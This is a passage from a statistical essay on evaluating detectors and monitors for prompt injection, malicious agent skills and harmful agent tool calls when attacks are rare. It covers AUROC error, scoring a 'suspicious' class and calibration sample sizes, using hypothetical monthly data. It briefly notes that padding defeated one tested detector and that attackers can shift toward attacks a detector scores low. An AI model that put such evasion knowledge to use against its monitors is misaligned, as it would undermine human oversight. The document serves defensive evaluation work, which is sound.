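AUROC is the average, across attacks, of the share of benign events that each attack outranks. With unlimited benign events, the evaluator would know each share exactly, but the average would still come from only 10 attacks. More benign events therefore cannot reduce the uncertainty that comes from which attacks happened to be in the test set.

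A widely used formula, which Hanley and McNeil published in 1982, puts the standard error of AUROC at

√{[A(1 − A) + (m − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (mn)}

where A is the AUROC, m is the number of attacks, n is the number of benign events, Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A). As n grows, this approaches √[(Q₂ − A²)/m]. For an AUROC of 0.9 and 10 attacks, the limit is √(0.0426/10), or 0.065.

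| Attacks | Benign events | Standard error of an AUROC of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.074 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.066 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 0.065 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.023 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 0.021 |

With 10 attacks, increasing the benign events from 100 to 10,000 barely changes the standard error of the AUROC, while adding 90 attacks cuts it by about two thirds. The formula assumes a particular spread of scores. The error is smaller if all attacks score about equally well, and it can reach 0.095 if 90% of attacks score above every benign event and the rest score below all of them. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors of 0.065 gives an interval from 0.77 to 1.03, which exceeds the maximum AUROC of 1.

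A detector can raise many false alarms even when its AUROC is high and precisely estimated. Suppose each of month A's 12 attacks outranks 99% of the 9,988 other sessions. AUROC is then 0.99, but about 100 other sessions rank above the attacks. To catch all 12 attacks, the detector must also flag those sessions, so its precision is about 12/112, or 0.11. Arp and colleagues therefore suggest calculating the area only over false positive rates that an operator could tolerate.

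### The precision-recall curve with few attacks

A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall as the threshold falls, so it shows false alarms that AUROC can hide. Average precision summarises the curve in one number. But the curve is unstable when the test set has few attacks, especially at its left end, where precision is based on the first few alerts.

If a detector ranks all 12 attacks first, average precision and AUROC are both 1. If one benign session then moves to the top of the list, precision at the first attack becomes 1/2, at the second 2/3, and so on up to 12/13. Average precision falls to 0.82, while AUROC falls by only 0.0001. With 120 attacks, the same benign session would lower average precision only to 0.96.

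The precision-recall curve also depends on prevalence. A detector that scores events at random has an average precision about equal to the prevalence, so an average precision of 0.2 is worse than chance on a balanced test set but far better than chance when only 0.12% of events are malicious. Abbasi and colleagues make average precision comparable across test sets by reweighting the precision at every threshold to a chosen attack rate. For their logistic regression, this gives an average precision of 0.523 at a 10% attack rate and 0.156 at 1%.

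These estimates remain imprecise after reweighting. At a 1% attack rate, each negative in the pool has about 100 times the weight of an attack, so a few high-scoring negatives can change the result considerably. The neural network's average precision at that rate was 0.265, with an interval from 0.177 to 0.442. The interval for its AUROC on the same sessions was much narrower, from 0.922 to 0.947.

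### A checklist for evaluators

Abbasi and colleagues end with seven recommendations for testing detectors that read agents' tool calls:

1. Report AUROC, reweighted average precision and precision at a fixed threshold for stated attack rates, with intervals from the whole test pool.
2. Describe the negatives behind each precision figure, and give the false positive rate for each kind of negative and the recall for each attack pattern.
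3. State how many of the test's tool calls use tools seen in training, and include a test with many new tools.
4. Choose thresholds without test data and report how they perform on each test set. If new tools are likely, hide some tool names during training.
5. Include a simple text classifier to see whether wording alone separates the classes, and vary the cues that attackers control.
6. When testing a detector on a second benchmark, also train and test one within that benchmark, and explain how unsuccessful attacks are labelled.
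7. Test released and untrained monitors in the same way, including their default verdicts at a stated attack rate.

The second recommendation may be the most useful to operators, because they can combine separate false positive rates to match their own traffic. None of the seven recommendations requires a minimum number of attacks or benign events. An evaluator with month A's 12 attacks could follow all seven and still report an AUROC of 0.9 with a standard error of 0.06.

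## What can be said about a suspicious class with few examples?

The suspicious class in month A has only 8 members, fewer than the malicious class. Its members are also harder to label, because a session is malicious if an attack took place, but whether it is suspicious depends partly on what an operator ought to do with it.

The suspicious label is used to send an event to a person when the evidence justifies neither releasing nor blocking it. Machine-learning researchers call this abstention. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (2026) describes it as handing difficult cases to a human or another model.

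How often a detector should abstain and send events to review depends on how harmful its mistakes are. Suppose releasing an attack carries a loss of 50, blocking a harmless event a loss of 10, and reviewing an event a loss of 1. If an event has probability p of being an attack, the average loss is 50p for releasing it and 10(1 − p) for blocking it. Review therefore has the lowest average loss when p is between 0.02 and 0.90.

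### Three meanings of "suspicious"

In this calculation, every event is either harmless or an attack, and "suspicious" means the detector is unsure which. A three-class test set, however, needs events whose true label is "suspicious", and its builders can mean three different things by that label.

An event may be labelled suspicious for several reasons. Some events are ambiguous, such as when an agent deletes a folder and the log does not show whether the user wanted it gone. More evidence would settle these cases. Other events are mild offences, such as a skill that asks for more permissions than it needs. Reviewers understand these fully, so more evidence would not help. An event may also count as suspicious because labellers disagreed about it, even if each of them was certain, and a clearer policy would help in those cases.

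The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) combines all three meanings in one class. The team's detector sorts prompts and responses into three levels of severity: safe, controversial and unsafe. The team defines content as controversial if its harmfulness depends on context or is open to disagreement. To find examples, the team trained strict and loose versions of a model and marked the cases where their labels conflicted as controversial.

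ClawHub's suspicious class is also mixed, though it is large. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) gives the registry's verdicts on 67,453 skills: 41,743 clean, 25,504 suspicious and 206 malicious. The paper describes "suspicious" as advice to review a skill before trusting it, and the class covers unclear disclosure, excessive permissions and conflicts between scanners. One suspicious skill, written by a known OpenClaw maintainer, is a genuine remote control for Roku televisions that also accepts commands through a poorly disclosed Telegram connection.

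Whether a benign label is an error depends on what "suspicious" means. A detector that labels a mild offence benign has missed it, but one that labels an ambiguous session benign may have judged well if the session later proves harmless.

### Six suspicious examples out of 659

A large dataset can still contain almost no suspicious examples, as in *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (Rai, 2026). In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program fetches documents related to a user's question and gives them to a language model along with the question. An attacker who controls one of the documents can hide instructions in it. Rai's detector, nokast-secureRAG, is a small language model that reads the question and the retrieved text together and labels the pair safe, suspicious or malicious-instruction.

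A larger model generated 5,233 labelled pairs, of which 3,116 were safe, 1,917 malicious and 200 suspicious. The suspicious pairs contain text that reads like an instruction and departs from the user's question but isn't clearly an attack. A second model, from a different family, labelled every pair without seeing the first label. The two models agreed on 4,973 pairs, or 95.0%. Rai set the other 260 aside and used pairs the models had agreed on to train the detector and measure its detection rates.

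| True class | Class support in test | Recall | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 342 | 0.974 | 0.951 to 0.986 |
| Suspicious | 6 | 0.167 | 0.030 to 0.564 |
| Malicious-instruction | 311 | 0.994 | 0.977 to 0.998 |

The detector labelled one of the six suspicious pairs correctly. Its accuracy over the three classes was 0.974, and would have been 0.973 with none of the six correct and 0.982 with all six correct. The macro average of the three recalls is much lower, at 0.71, but six pairs determine one of those recalls. Rai warns that the suspicious recall is too noisy to support a strong claim either way, and that accuracy cannot be used to judge performance on this class.

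The detector labelled four of the five missed suspicious pairs malicious, so it would still have stopped them. It would have passed only one as safe. Counting any flag as a success gives 5 of 6, or 0.83, with a Wilson interval from 0.44 to 0.97. The Hugging Face model card *nokast-secureRAG-0.5B* tells users to block or flag anything that is not labelled safe, and 5 of 6 is the relevant result for those who follow that advice. An operator who blocks malicious text and sends suspicious text to a reviewer would have blocked four borderline documents that a person should have seen.

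The suspicious label also did little to catch unfamiliar attacks. Rai tested the detector on 300 passages from PoisonedRAG, a benchmark in which attackers plant false facts instead of instructions. The detector labelled 298 of them safe. Rai reasonably considers such attacks outside the detector's scope, but operators should not assume that a detector with a suspicious label will apply it to unfamiliar inputs.

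### What agreement filters remove

Rai does not report how many of the 200 suspicious pairs passed the label check. The test split originally had 740 pairs, including 240 safe and malicious ones made for a separate experiment. If Rai divided the rest at random, about 20 suspicious pairs went into the test split, and the check removed about 14 of them. The second model would then have confirmed about 30% of the suspicious labels in the test split, although it agreed with 95% of labels overall.

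Keeping only agreed labels is a sensible way to remove mistakes from clear classes. If labellers disagree because one of them overlooked an attack, the label is doubtful and little is lost by dropping the event. But the suspicious class exists for borderline events, which labellers disagree about because they are borderline, so the same filter removes most of them. The few that remain are also unusual, since two labellers independently found them suspicious.

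If a second reviewer confirmed each of month A's 8 suspicious sessions with probability 0.3, an average of 2.4 would remain. There would be a 6% chance that none remained, in which case recall for the suspicious class would be undefined.

Removing disputed events can also make a detector look better than it is. *Agreeing to Disagree* (2021) found that offensive-language classifiers scored much lower on test items with low annotator agreement, and warns that leaving such items out of a test can by itself produce high scores.

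The medical study *From Days to Minutes* (2026) shows an alternative, which is to keep the examples on which reviewers disagree. Three clinicians and an AI agent each judged the urgency of 500 readings from patients monitored at home. The clinicians were unanimous on only 42.8% of the readings. They gave three different answers on 33, so an analysis based on majority votes had to exclude those. A second analysis kept all 500 by using the highest urgency that any clinician had assigned. This method favours caution, and a single nervous reviewer can raise the reference label for a reading, but it keeps the hardest cases in the test.

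Rai kept disputed labels in one experiment, which placed the same sentence in a harmless document and in an attack. The second model had disputed about half of the 120 cases, but Rai kept them all because the way they were built determined the right answer. The detector labelled both versions correctly in 75% of cases, compared with 17.5% for a keyword filter. The suspicious pairs had no comparable way to determine the right answer, but a separate row for the disputed ones would still have shown how the detector labels them.

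### Does suspicious recall have one right answer?

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, collected 125 actions that a coding agent might take, many of them deliberately hard to judge, and labelled 42 safe, 52 in need of approval and 31 to be blocked. Language models playing three kinds of reviewer (cautious, pragmatic and strict about compliance) labelled the same actions. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.52, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

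The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe and the cautious one 45, so they disagreed about at least 42 of the 125. The majority vote of the three reviewers matched Turan's label 74% of the time. Because the reviewers were models told to have different attitudes to risk, the kappa of 0.52 does not measure how much people would agree.

But people also disagree. In *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026), three computer-science students judged whether AI agents should go ahead with each of 156 proposed actions, ask for permission, request a missing fact or refuse. All three students gave the same answer for 79 actions, two agreed on another 70, and all three differed on the remaining 7. They agreed more on whether the agent should act than on which of the four answers to give, with a Krippendorff's alpha (which, like kappa, corrects for chance) of 0.543 for the first and 0.437 for the second.

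A score can depend heavily on who labelled the examples. Claude Sonnet 5's agreement with the students varied by up to 25.3 percentage points depending on which student Pochampally used as the reference. The ranking of the ten models tested was much more stable, with rank correlations between 0.830 and 0.976. A comparison of detectors may therefore be reliable even when their individual scores are not, although these rankings are based on far more than 8 events.

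Suspicious recall in month A could change with the reviewer even if the detector's labels stayed the same. Of the three suspicious sessions that the detector released, a more tolerant reviewer might consider two benign, which would raise recall from 4/8 (0.50) to 4/6 (0.67). A stricter reviewer might find 8 more suspicious sessions among the 9,880 that both the detector and the original reviewers considered benign, which would lower recall to 4/16 (0.25).

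Recall on the suspicious class has no single correct value until someone defines what the label means. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) used a fairly precise definition, under which a skill was positive if it showed a definite concern that warranted human review. Two annotators with experience in software security judged 180 ClawHub skills separately, then settled their disagreements by discussion. They found that 69 skills warranted review and 111 did not. This definition matches the purpose of a suspicious label, and the discussion kept contested skills in the test. Xiong and Zhang acknowledge that the result still depends on how readily the annotators would call for a review.

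### What each way of scoring loses

Of the 8 suspicious sessions in month A, the detector labelled 3 benign, 4 suspicious and 1 malicious.

| Scoring method | Result in month A | Information lost |
|---|---|---|
| Exact suspicious recall | 4/8 = 0.50 | Whether the detector released or blocked the sessions it mislabelled |
| Merge suspicious with malicious | 16/20 = 0.80 | Which class the detector missed, and whether it blocked the attacks |
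| Merge suspicious with benign | Malicious recall 9/12 = 0.75; 7 of 8 suspicious sessions count as correct | The three suspicious sessions that no reviewer saw |
| Cost of each confusion | 15 for the suspicious class, 176 for the month | The number of errors of each kind |
| Distance from labellers' answers | 1.2 per suspicious session, with assumed votes | Whether the detector released or blocked the sessions |
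| Row of counts | 3, 4, 1 | Nothing, but there is no single score for ranking detectors |

Merging suspicious with malicious raises the class support to 20 and suits an operator who handles both labels the same way. The detector flagged 5 of 8 suspicious sessions and 11 of 12 malicious ones. Merging also makes it easier to compare tools with different outputs. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) reduces the output of every skill scanner it tests to malicious or benign before scoring.

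The merged recall can be badly misleading when one class is much larger. In the ClawHub data, the scanner SkillSpector flagged 19,209 of the 25,504 suspicious skills but only 14 of the 206 malicious ones. Its merged recall is 0.75, even though it missed 93% of the malicious skills. VirusTotal flagged 150 of the malicious skills but has a merged recall of only 0.13. Neither figure cleanly measures accuracy, because the registry's verdicts came from a language model that had seen the scanners' results. But the results do show that suspicious skills are often a different kind of problem from malicious ones, and that a scanner can be good at finding one and poor at finding the other.

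Merging the suspicious class with the benign class makes sense if the only question is which events to block. But the 3 suspicious sessions that the detector released then count as true negatives, so the score doesn't distinguish them from benign sessions it released.

The direction of the merge can also change which detector looks best. The Qwen Team scored its largest model on seven English prompt benchmarks, first counting controversial as unsafe and then as safe. On the Aegis benchmark, F1 was 91.4 with the first merge and 76.0 with the second, while on a benchmark from OpenAI it was 68.8 and 81.3. The team reports an average of 90.0 and states that this uses the higher-scoring merge for each benchmark. With the same merge for all seven, the average is 86.2 or 86.3, below the 87.0 of PolyGuard, a competing detector with only one setting. An operator can choose a setting to suit a policy,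 but has no test labels to guide the choice.

*AgentAuditor* (Luo et al., 2025) reports results under both a strict and a lenient standard for ambiguous agent records. GPT-4.1 scored 10.3 points higher under the lenient standard, while Gemini-2 scored 13.2 points higher under the strict one. Reporting both lets readers see how much the results depend on the borderline cases.

Scoring by cost weights each confusion by its seriousness. Under Turan's costs, releasing an action costs 5 if it needed approval and 50 if it should have been blocked. Reviewing an action costs nothing if it needed approval and 1 otherwise. If every suspicious or malicious label in month A leads to a review, the three suspicious sessions that are released cost 15. Among the malicious sessions, the one released costs 50 and the 11 reviewed cost 11. The 100 false alarms cost 100, for a total of 176. Releasing everything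 would cost 640.

These totals depend on the chosen costs. Turan notes that reviewing almost everything has the lowest total cost on the 125 actions because of the 50-to-1 cost ratio. Giving every review the same cost is also a simplification, because reviewers get tired. In one of Turan's simulations, which assumes that reviewers become less reliable after 50 reviews, sending every action to review let through 39% of the dangerous ones, while sending 72% of actions let through only 22%.

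*Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) derives the penalty for each error from the labellers, so that an error on a disputed event is penalised less than one on a clear event. This is fair to a detector that fails where people also disagree. It is awkward for a suspicious class, because errors on the events that most need a reviewer receive the smallest penalties.

Evaluators can also keep all the labellers' answers and measure how far the detector's answer is from them. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) mentions the Manhattan distance, which is the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of shares. Suppose five labellers had judged each suspicious session in month A, with one voting benign, three suspicious and one malicious, so that the shares are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. A detector that answers "suspicious" has shares of 0, 1 and 0, so its distance is 0.2 +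 0.4 + 0.2, or 0.8. If it answers "benign" or "malicious", the distance is 1.6. The average over the 8 sessions is 1.2.

This method preserves disagreement, but it needs several labels for every event, and here it penalises releasing a session as much as blocking it. It can also make detectors look much worse. *How Accurate Does It Feel?* (2023) reports that measured performance fell drastically when Gordon and colleagues compared classifiers with each annotator's stable opinion instead of a single agreed label.

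These calculations don't add any events, so the estimates remain imprecise. The Wilson interval for exact recall is 0.22 to 0.78 when 4 of 8 sessions are classified correctly, and the interval for the share flagged is 0.31 to 0.86 when 5 of 8 are flagged. With so few sessions, the row of counts is the most useful result to publish, because readers can use it to merge classes or apply costs as they choose.

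Medicine has a similar convention for tests that return neither a positive nor a negative result. In *Intermediate, indeterminate, and uninterpretable diagnostic test results*, Simel, Feussner and colleagues (1987) proposed expanding the usual four-cell table to six cells, so that investigators would not drop such results or force them into the wrong cell. The extra cells are for uncertain test results, but a detector's suspicious class also needs its own row of true labels. Another option, described in EQUATOR Network's *Indeterminate results*, is to count every indeterminate result as an error. With malicious as the target in month A, this would raise the false positive rate from 0.0021 to 0.0105, because the detector labelled 84 non-malicious sessions suspicious.

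For month A, the evaluator could write: "Of 8 suspicious sessions, the detector released 3, sent 4 to review and blocked 1." The report should also state what the reviewers meant by suspicious and how they settled disagreements. If the reviewers use the same definition the following month, the evaluator can add the two months' counts. Months A and B together have 6 sessions released, 8 sent to review and 2 blocked, and the interval for exact recall narrows to 0.28 to 0.72.

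## How many events does a calibration check need?

The rule for choosing between releasing, reviewing and blocking a session works only if the detector's probabilities are right. If one in twenty sessions with a stated probability of 0.01 turns out to be an attack, the operator is releasing sessions that a person should have reviewed. To check this, an evaluator compares stated probabilities with observed frequencies at several probability levels, and needs attacks in the data at each level.

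Most research on how many events a calibration check needs comes from medicine. Medical statisticians call a patient who has the outcome an "event" and any other patient a "non-event", so their events correspond to attacks here.

### Measuring calibration in month A

Suppose the detector gave every session in month A one of three probabilities of being malicious. The 30 sessions it labelled malicious were those with a probability of 0.30 or 0.80.

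| Stated probability | Sessions | Expected attacks | Observed attacks | Observed share | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0004 | 9,970 | 4 | 3 | 0.0003 | 0.0001 to 0.0009 |
| 0.30 | 20 | 6 | 4 | 0.20 | 0.06 to 0.44 |
| 0.80 | 10 | 8 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.19 to 0.81 |
| All | 10,000 | 18 | 12 | 0.0012 | 0.0006 to 0.0021 |

A reliability diagram plots the observed share in each group, or bin, against the average stated probability. For a perfectly calibrated detector, the points lie on the diagonal. All three of month A's points lie below it, which suggests that the detector's probabilities are too high. But each interval includes the stated probability, even in the last group, where the probabilities implied 8 attacks and 5 occurred. The evaluator would need about 100 sessions with a stated probability of 0.80, or ten months of data, to narrow that group's interval to about 0.40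 to 0.60.

Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number, the average gap between stated probability and observed share, weighted by the number of sessions in each bin:

ECE = Σ (sessions in bin / all sessions) × |observed share − average stated probability|

In month A, the gaps amount to 1, 2 and 3 attacks, so ECE is 6/10,000, or 0.0006. It is this low only because 9,970 sessions have probabilities close to zero. On the 30 flagged sessions alone, ECE is 5/30, or 0.17.

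ECE is also biased upwards in small samples. The formula takes absolute values, so chance deviations in different bins add up instead of cancelling. In a bin of 10 sessions where the predicted and true probabilities are both 0.5, chance alone produces an average gap of 0.12 between the predicted probability and the observed rate. The gap falls to 0.04 with 100 sessions and 0.013 with 1,000. A perfectly calibrated detector would have an average ECE of about 0.09 on month A's 30 flagged sessions, so roughly half of the 0.17 could be chance. Using fewer bins reduces this bias, but then probabilities that are too high can cancel out ones that are too low in the same bin. An ECE is hard to interpret without the number of bins and the number of events in each.

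The ratio of observed to expected events (O/E) compares totals. Month A had 12 attacks and the detector expected 18, so O/E is 0.67. Riley, Debray and colleagues (2021), in *Minimum sample size for external validation of a clinical prediction model*, use this approximation for the standard error of its logarithm, where π is the prevalence and O the number of observed events:

√((1 − π)/O)

For a rare class, the standard error is close to 1/√O, so the number of non-events barely affects it. With 12 attacks it is 0.29, and the interval for O/E runs from 0.38 to 1.17.

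O/E can equal 1 even if the detector overstates high probabilities and understates low ones, because the two errors cancel. The calibration slope is meant to catch this. To find it, the evaluator converts each stated probability p into log-odds, L = ln(p/(1 − p)), and fits a logistic regression to the true labels:

log-odds of an attack = a + bL

The slope is b, and its ideal value is 1. A slope below 1 means the stated probabilities are too extreme, with high ones too high and low ones too low. The calibration intercept is the value of a when the evaluator fixes b at 1, and its ideal value is 0. A negative intercept means the probabilities are too high overall.

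For month A, the intercept is −0.72 (interval −1.46 to 0.02), which would mean the true odds of an attack are about half the predicted odds. The slope is 0.90 (0.74 to 1.07). Riley and colleagues treat O/E and the slope together as only a weak check of calibration, because both can be 1 while the probabilities in some range are wrong.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for an attack and 0 otherwise. It measures both calibration and the ability to separate the classes. Lower scores are better, but a rare class has little effect on the score. A rule that gives every session in month A a probability of zero is off by 1 on the 12 attack sessions and by 0 on the rest, so its Brier score is 12/10,000, or 0.0012. In 2012 Wallace and Dahabreh proposed computing the score separately for each class, which would give this rule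 the worst possible score, 1, on the attack class.

| Month A | ECE | Brier score | Brier score, malicious sessions | Brier score, other sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | 0.0006 | 0.0010 | 0.43 | 0.0005 |
| Always 0 | 0.0012 | 0.0012 | 1 | 0 |
| Always 0.0012 | 0 | 0.0012 | 0.998 | 0.000001 |

The rule in the last row gives every session the month's actual attack rate. It has a perfect ECE, although it cannot tell an attack from a harmless session. The detector's overall Brier score is only slightly better than those of the two useless rules, but the Brier score on malicious sessions clearly separates the detector from both.

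The separate scores have drawbacks too. A rule that assigns every session a probability of 1 gets a perfect score on malicious sessions, so readers need both scores. The malicious score does not measure calibration, because even well-calibrated probabilities are low for most attacks that resemble ordinary traffic. It is also based on only 12 sessions, so the detector's score of 0.43 has a standard error of about 0.12.

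### When there are no attacks

Suppose the detector assigned a probability of 0.30 to each of 16 of its 21 false alarms in month B, 0.80 to each of the other 5, and 0.0004 to each of the remaining 9,979 sessions. These probabilities add up to 12.8 expected attacks, but none occurred.

| Measure, month B | Detector | Always 0 |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.0013 | 0 |
| O/E | 0/12.8 = 0 | 0/0, undefined |
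| Intercept and slope | No finite estimate | Not computable |
| Brier score | 0.0005 | 0 |
| Brier score, malicious sessions | 0/0, undefined | 0/0, undefined |

The observed share is zero in every bin, so each bin's gap equals its average predicted probability. ECE is therefore the average probability over the whole month, 12.8/10,000. A detector can improve it only by predicting lower probabilities, and one that always outputs zero gets a perfect score. The same is true of the Brier score, which becomes the average squared probability.

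The intercept and slope fail for a different reason. Logistic regression estimates the intercept a and slope b by maximizing the probability of the observed labels. Without any attacks, lowering a always makes the labels more probable, whatever the slope, so no finite value of a is best and the search never ends. Software may still stop after a set number of steps and print a large negative intercept with a very large standard error. The calculation cannot start for the rule that always outputs zero, because the log-odds of zero are minus infinity.

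Non-events are needed for the same reason. In a test set that contains only attacks, the intercept grows without limit, and ECE is 1 minus the average stated probability, so a detector that always outputs 1 gets a perfect ECE of 0. Even when both classes are present, the slope is infinite if every attack has a higher stated probability than every non-attack session, which is more likely when there are few attacks.

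An O/E of zero still shows that the stated probabilities were too high for month B. If they had been right and the sessions were independent, the chance of no attacks that month would have been about two in 100 million. By the rule of three, the true expected number of attacks was probably below 3, which puts the underlying O/E below 3/12.8, or 0.23.

But Month B may just have been quiet. A stated probability depends partly on how common attacks are, so no fixed set of probabilities can match both a busy month and a quiet one. The detector predicted too many attacks in total for Month B, but we can't tell from that month whether a probability of 0.80 is right when attackers are active.

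### The 100-event rule and its critics

Medical researchers face the same problem when they test models that predict risks such as a patient's risk of heart disease, and many have used very few events. *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model* (Collins, Ogundimu and Altman, 2015) cites two published tests as warnings. One had eight deaths among 155 patients. The other had a single event and reported an AUROC-type score of 1.00 with an interval from 1.00 to 1.00.

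To find out how many events are enough, one study applied six published models that predict the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease or diabetes to the records of more than two million patients in the UK. It treated each model's results on the full data as the true values. It then drew 10,000 random samples at each of twelve sizes, from 5 events to 1,000, and compared the results from the samples with those values.

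With 10 or fewer events, the calibration curves were of little use. With 100 events, the average error in the performance measures was small, and the calibration curves were accurate for three of the six models. For the other three, even samples with 1,000 events did not fully reveal the errors at high predicted risks. Collins and colleagues recommend at least 100 events and preferably 200 or more. Vergouwe and colleagues had earlier arrived at a minimum of 100 events and 100 non-events, based on the number needed to detect a drop in performance.

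Even when the average error over thousands of samples is small, the estimate from any one sample can be imprecise. *External validation of clinical prediction models* (Snell, Archer and colleagues, 2021) therefore simulated tests of models with known calibration and measured the width of the confidence intervals. The simulations varied the number of events, the prevalence, and the spread of the predicted log-odds. With a wide spread and a prevalence of around 5%, 100 events gave a confidence interval for the calibration slope about 0.4 wide, such as 0.8 to 1.2. With a very narrow spread, the interval was more than 1 wide even with about 500 events.

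They also simulated tests of a real model for diagnosing deep vein thrombosis, which affected 22% of the patients:

| Events in the test | Average width of slope interval | Average width of O/E interval | Average width of AUROC interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 100 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.09 |
| About 200 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.06 |

Estimating this model's calibration slope with an interval 0.2 wide requires 2,430 patients, 531 of them with thrombosis. Estimating its AUROC with an interval 0.1 wide requires only 85 events. A test set can therefore be large enough to show that a model ranks patients well but too small to show whether its probabilities are right.

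Riley and colleagues replaced the simulations with formulas. For the slope, let w = p(1 − p), and let A, B and C be the averages of w, wL and wL² over the test set. For a well-calibrated model, the number of patients needed to reach a chosen standard error SE is

N = A / (SE² × (AC − B²))

They applied their formulas to a model that predicts the failure of mechanical heart valves, with a prevalence of 1.8%.

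| Measure | Target interval | Patients needed | Events among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| O/E | 0.62 to 1.62 | 909 | 16 |
| AUROC | 0.75 to 0.85 | 4,252 | 77 |
| Calibration slope | 0.9 to 1.1 | 9,835 | 177 |

The slope target requires the most patients, 9,835, so it sets the size of the test set. The O/E target is loose, but Riley and colleagues accept it because, at 1.8% prevalence, an O/E of 1.62 means that observed and predicted risk differ by only 1.1 percentage points. They also calculated that estimating net benefit, which weighs true alarms against false ones at a chosen threshold, requires 6,443 patients, including 116 with events.

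These numbers are sensitive to assumptions about predictions the evaluator has not yet seen. When Riley and colleagues judged the spread of the log-odds by eye from a published chart and assumed a normal distribution, the sample size required for the calibration slope fell from 9,835 patients to 4,555. They recommend a pilot study when the distribution is unknown.

The target precision matters even more. *Estimation of required sample size for external validation of risk models* (Pavlou, Qu and colleagues, 2021) reports that 40 to 280 events are enough to estimate the slope with a standard error of 0.15, depending on the model and the prevalence. The figure of 531 events for the thrombosis model assumes a standard error of about 0.05, and cutting the standard error to a third takes about nine times as many events.

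The rules of thumb are still defensible because they are easy to apply, and a requirement of 100 events would have ruled out the worst published tests. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, accept them as a starting point but warn that they can lead researchers to include too few patients or waste money on too many. They illustrate the danger of small tests with 100 simulated studies of a perfectly calibrated covid-19 model, each with about 43 events. Where the model's predicted risk was 0.9, the observed risk on the calibration curves ranged from about 0.6 to 1.

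### Do the medical numbers apply to attacks?

At month A's prevalence, collecting 100 attacks would take about 83,000 sessions, or more than eight months. Collecting 177, the number of events in the heart-valve example, would take about 147,500 sessions, or almost 15 months. A detector may not need that many.

Estimating the slope may take fewer events. Month A's slope interval is 0.34 wide with only 12 attacks, about the same as for the thrombosis model with 200 events. It is this narrow because the log-odds are widely spread, at −7.8 for most sessions and −0.8 or 1.4 for the flagged ones. With that spread, a slope near 1 mainly confirms that attacks are far more common among flagged sessions than among the rest. If only 1 of the 10 sessions with a probability of 0.80 had been an attack, the slope would have fallen from 0.90 to 0.77. That drop would only hint at a problem, even though the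 detector would have overstated the risk of those sessions by a factor of eight.

Rarity by itself does not make the medical event counts too low. Snell and colleagues found that, for the same number of events, estimates were more precise when the outcome was rarer, because there were more non-events. But they tested only prevalences of about 5% and above, and even the heart-valve example has 15 times the prevalence of month A.

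The medical formulas assume that patients are independent, so a test set of related attacks needs more events than they give. A hundred attacks from five campaigns may have an effective support closer to five than to a hundred.

The formulas also assume that the test set represents the population on which the model will be used. Suppose a detector is perfectly calibrated on a test set that is half attacks, and it gives a session a 0.90 probability of being an attack, which is odds of 9 to 1. If the detector's behaviour is unchanged at month A's prevalence, the odds fall to about 0.011, so the true probability is about 1.1%. A balanced test set with more attacks would give a more precise estimate of calibration, but still at the wrong prevalence. An evaluator can correct the odds for a known prevalence, but operators rarely know next month's attack rate.

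The largest difference is that attackers, unlike heart valves, can adapt to the model. They can learn which attacks receive low scores and use more of them. If they copied the three attacks that month A's detector missed and launched 30 of that kind, the lowest group would contain at least 30 attacks when the detector's scores implied 4. Nobody could have predicted this from older attacks, however many they had. Padding defeated one of the detectors that Abbasi and colleagues tested, so it must also have drastically lowered that detector's scores for attacks.

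An operator who waits 15 months for 177 attacks gets a precise check, but it may describe attacks that nobody uses any more, while last month's 12 attacks are current but too few. The medical results suggest a partial solution, because a rough O/E requires about a tenth as many events as a precise slope. An operator could check the total every month or two and adjust the intercept, while collecting attacks for longer to check the slope. A monthly total would show that the attack rate had changed, but not which kind of attack had changed.

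The medical numbers are most useful for estimating sampling error in a fixed population of independent attacks. Meeting them does not guarantee calibration on new attacks. The suspicious class also needs its own check, and month A has only 8 suspicious sessions.

### One calibration error for a whole system

Recent tests of System One models could inform tests of detectors for rare events. These models choose among supplied options and return a probability for each, without writing out any reasoning. Developers can use them as cheap components for an agent's decisions. In *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) tested fourteen of these models, along with three ordinary language models read out in a similar way, on choosing an agent's next action.

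The reported ECEs, calculated with 15 bins over each system's decisions, range from 2.6% to 26.6%. ECE does not show whether a system is overconfident or underconfident, but comparing its average confidence with its accuracy does. Gemma-4-31B was overconfident, with an average confidence of 0.98 and an accuracy of 0.79. Vega-27B was underconfident, with an average confidence of 0.51 and an accuracy of 0.78. Quyet-1.0-Large had a low ECE of 6.0%, but it answered only 21% of the decisions.

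A pooled ECE over thousands of decisions is nearly useless for a rare class, though it is reasonable for comparing systems in general use. Even if the detector had been completely certain of all 30 sessions it labelled malicious in month A, and wrong every time, those sessions would have added only 0.003 to a pooled ECE, about a ninth of the smallest value Li and colleagues found.

Some of an agent's wrong actions are much worse than others. In one of the simulated environments, a text-based cooking game, 6% of the errors that systems made after reading the facts correctly could not be undone, compared with 20% of those made after misreading a fact. A pooled ECE does not show whether the systems were confident or unsure before making those errors. An evaluator would need a separate reliability diagram for decisions where an irreversible action was available, with enough irreversible errors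 to populate its bins.

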